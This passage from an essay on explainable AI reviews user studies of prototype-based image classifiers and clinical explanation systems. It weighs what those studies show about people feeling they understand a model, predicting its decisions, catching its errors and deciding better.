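Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues simplified some explanations to make the task manageable. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions to reach a label, for example, but participants made only the last two themselves. If complexity makes an explanation harder to use, removing it makes comparisons between methods unfair. Kim and colleagues also compared their participants' performance with chance, not with that of people who saw no explanation. They reasoned that without names or explanations, people would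 have had no basis for answering. The study therefore cannot show whether the explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) also criticize Kim and colleagues for hiding the similarity scores, sorting the prototypes by species in a way the networks do not, and using ProtoPNet's misleading boxes. They think people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale.

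### Guessing the label without seeing the likeness

Davoodi and colleagues ran experiments with paid online workers, using images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. They asked the workers whether a prototype marked a relevant part of its subject, whether it resembled the patch it matched, and which label the network had chosen. For the last question, the workers saw the ten strongest matches. The table gives results for the five networks they tested with all three questions.

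| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match looks alike | Label guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People rejected most of the matches as dissimilar but nearly always guessed ProtoPNet's label, probably because the display revealed it. Each prototype came with a number identifying its species and a percentage showing the strength of the match. If eight of the ten strongest matches have the number 14, anyone can guess 14 without looking at the photographs. Davoodi and colleagues could have measured this effect by showing another group the numbers without the pictures.

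They also kept only the photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes, used alone, gave the same label as the full set. This makes the task fair, but it leaves out the decisions that ten comparisons explain worst. For ProtoPool, only 12% of the decisions about birds passed this check. The high scores therefore show that people can follow the final vote when a few matches determine it, but not that they know what the network found similar.

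In a smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people a set of prototypes and asked which of ten everyday classes the prototypes belonged to. Participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, although they considered only 27% and 20% of the individual prototypes completely useful. Many of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed most of an object, such as a whole snowmobile, and recognizing a snowmobile is much easier than predicting how the network will label a new photograph.

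### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies test whether people can tell what a prototype stands for. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) tested a way of repairing prototypes that mix several things, such as a bird's head and its wing. They recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three image collections, and showed each person ten prototypes from PIP-Net. Participants said whether each prototype's patches showed a single concept. They judged 92% of the bird prototypes inconsistent, along with 86% of those for cars and 71% of those for pets.

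These percentages do not apply to PIP-Net's prototypes in general, because an algorithm had picked out the ten that seemed most mixed. *Tell me why* (2025) used a fairer sample for a different network, drawing 50 images per prototype at random from those in which the prototype had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one category, such as "breast". The PIP-Net study counted mixed prototypes, whereas *Tell me why* measured the share of images that agree, but much of the contrast probably comes from how each study chose its examples.

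Participants in the study by Michalski and colleagues then sorted each mixed prototype's patches into two groups, and the software trained a separate prototype for each group. The participants rated 80% to 88% of the results more consistent than before. The study did not compare these with prototypes split in some other way, and people may tend to approve of a division they have just made. For pets, participants agreed about the sorting only 50% of the time, so a prototype that one person finds clear may still seem mixed to another. Neither study tested whether clearer prototypes help people predict the network or notice its errors.

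*EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to already trained networks, and its study tested whether people could spot the networks' errors. Participants recognized correct predictions significantly more often than chance for both everyday objects and birds, but had trouble identifying wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern four years earlier with other networks.

*ProDG* (2026) describes a method that generates pictures to serve as prototypes. Participants chose which of two explanations better matched a photograph, one made from the classes the network had rated highest and the other from classes picked at random. They did significantly better than chance on everyday objects and less well on birds, whose species look alike. Random classes are easy to rule out, but a user trying to catch a mistake usually has to choose between two species that both seem plausible.

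Designers may be able to help by choosing different examples. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites older research in which examples near the boundary between two classes often taught people more than the examples closest to the input. For the bird classifier, that would mean replacing a third cardinal with a tanager that the classifier almost labeled "cardinal". A pair of photographs on either side of the boundary might reveal that the classifier relies on a feeder, while three similar cardinals would not.

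Evidence from medicine is harder to apply, because the studies often use models other than neural networks. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) reports a test with ten clinicians and 16 cases. The model linked medical variables by probabilities and had no opaque features. For each comparison, one clinician saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw an explanation of its reasoning. The explanation did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.82), although 71% of the clinicians' own accounts resembled it. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

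More trust would not necessarily have been an improvement, because a doctor who trusts every answer more will also accept more of the wrong ones. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reviews research that treats "calibrated trust" as the goal, which means relying on a system only as far as its reliability justifies.

### Feeling, predicting, correcting and deciding

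The experiments measure four outcomes that need not go together, and each bears on different views of explanation.

People's feeling that they understand is the weakest evidence for any of the views, because people can also feel satisfied with a false explanation. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it. The rating fell to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. They said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6% to 11% more accurate, depending on the stakes. This shows that people like having explanations, which gives some support to those who design them with an audience in mind.

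The results on prediction support the view that good explanations are simpler than the calculation. The best example is the husky heatmaps, which left out nearly everything the network computed and still helped people predict its decisions. The two-feature price formula is weaker evidence because it was the complete formula of a simple model, not a simplified account of a complicated one. The fox results support the view that opaque features leave a decision unexplained, since people who knew which parts of the image the network relied on, but not what it detected there, predicted no better than people who had seen no heatmap.

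Catching errors matters most to defenders of comparison accounts, who hope that users will notice a bad match by looking at it, but so far users mostly have not. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since few participants can have known 200 species of bird, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing bird experts. An expert would certainly notice a mismatched wing bar, but knowing about birds would be little help if the network had matched the patches by their JPEG compression, as in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

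Better decisions are the hardest outcome to connect with explanation. In the price experiments, having a model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, but seeing how it worked did not improve them further. A message saying that the strange apartment was strange helped people with that apartment, although it contained no information about the model's calculation. This fits the view that what people need depends on their task. Better decisions also do not show that anyone has received an explanation, because a warning or a reminder of how often the model is right could have the same effect.

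No participants in these experiments saw the full trace of a neural network's calculations. If researchers showed people one and found no benefit, that would be evidence against the claim that a trace helps users. It would not refute Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. They would expect most people to gain nothing from seeing billions of multiplications.

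The eight-feature price formula supports this reply. The formula determined every price exactly and used only familiar features, yet the people who could see it were the worst at guessing the model's prices. It would be odd to conclude that the formula did not explain how the model reached those prices. The participants had an explanation of the calculation but failed to use it in the time they were willing to spend.

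Defenders of the trace who reply that poor results with users don't count against it as an explanation can't cite good results in its favour, so they have to rely on philosophical argument alone. Designers of prototype networks can't give the same reply, because they present their networks' comparisons as explanations that people can follow and check.
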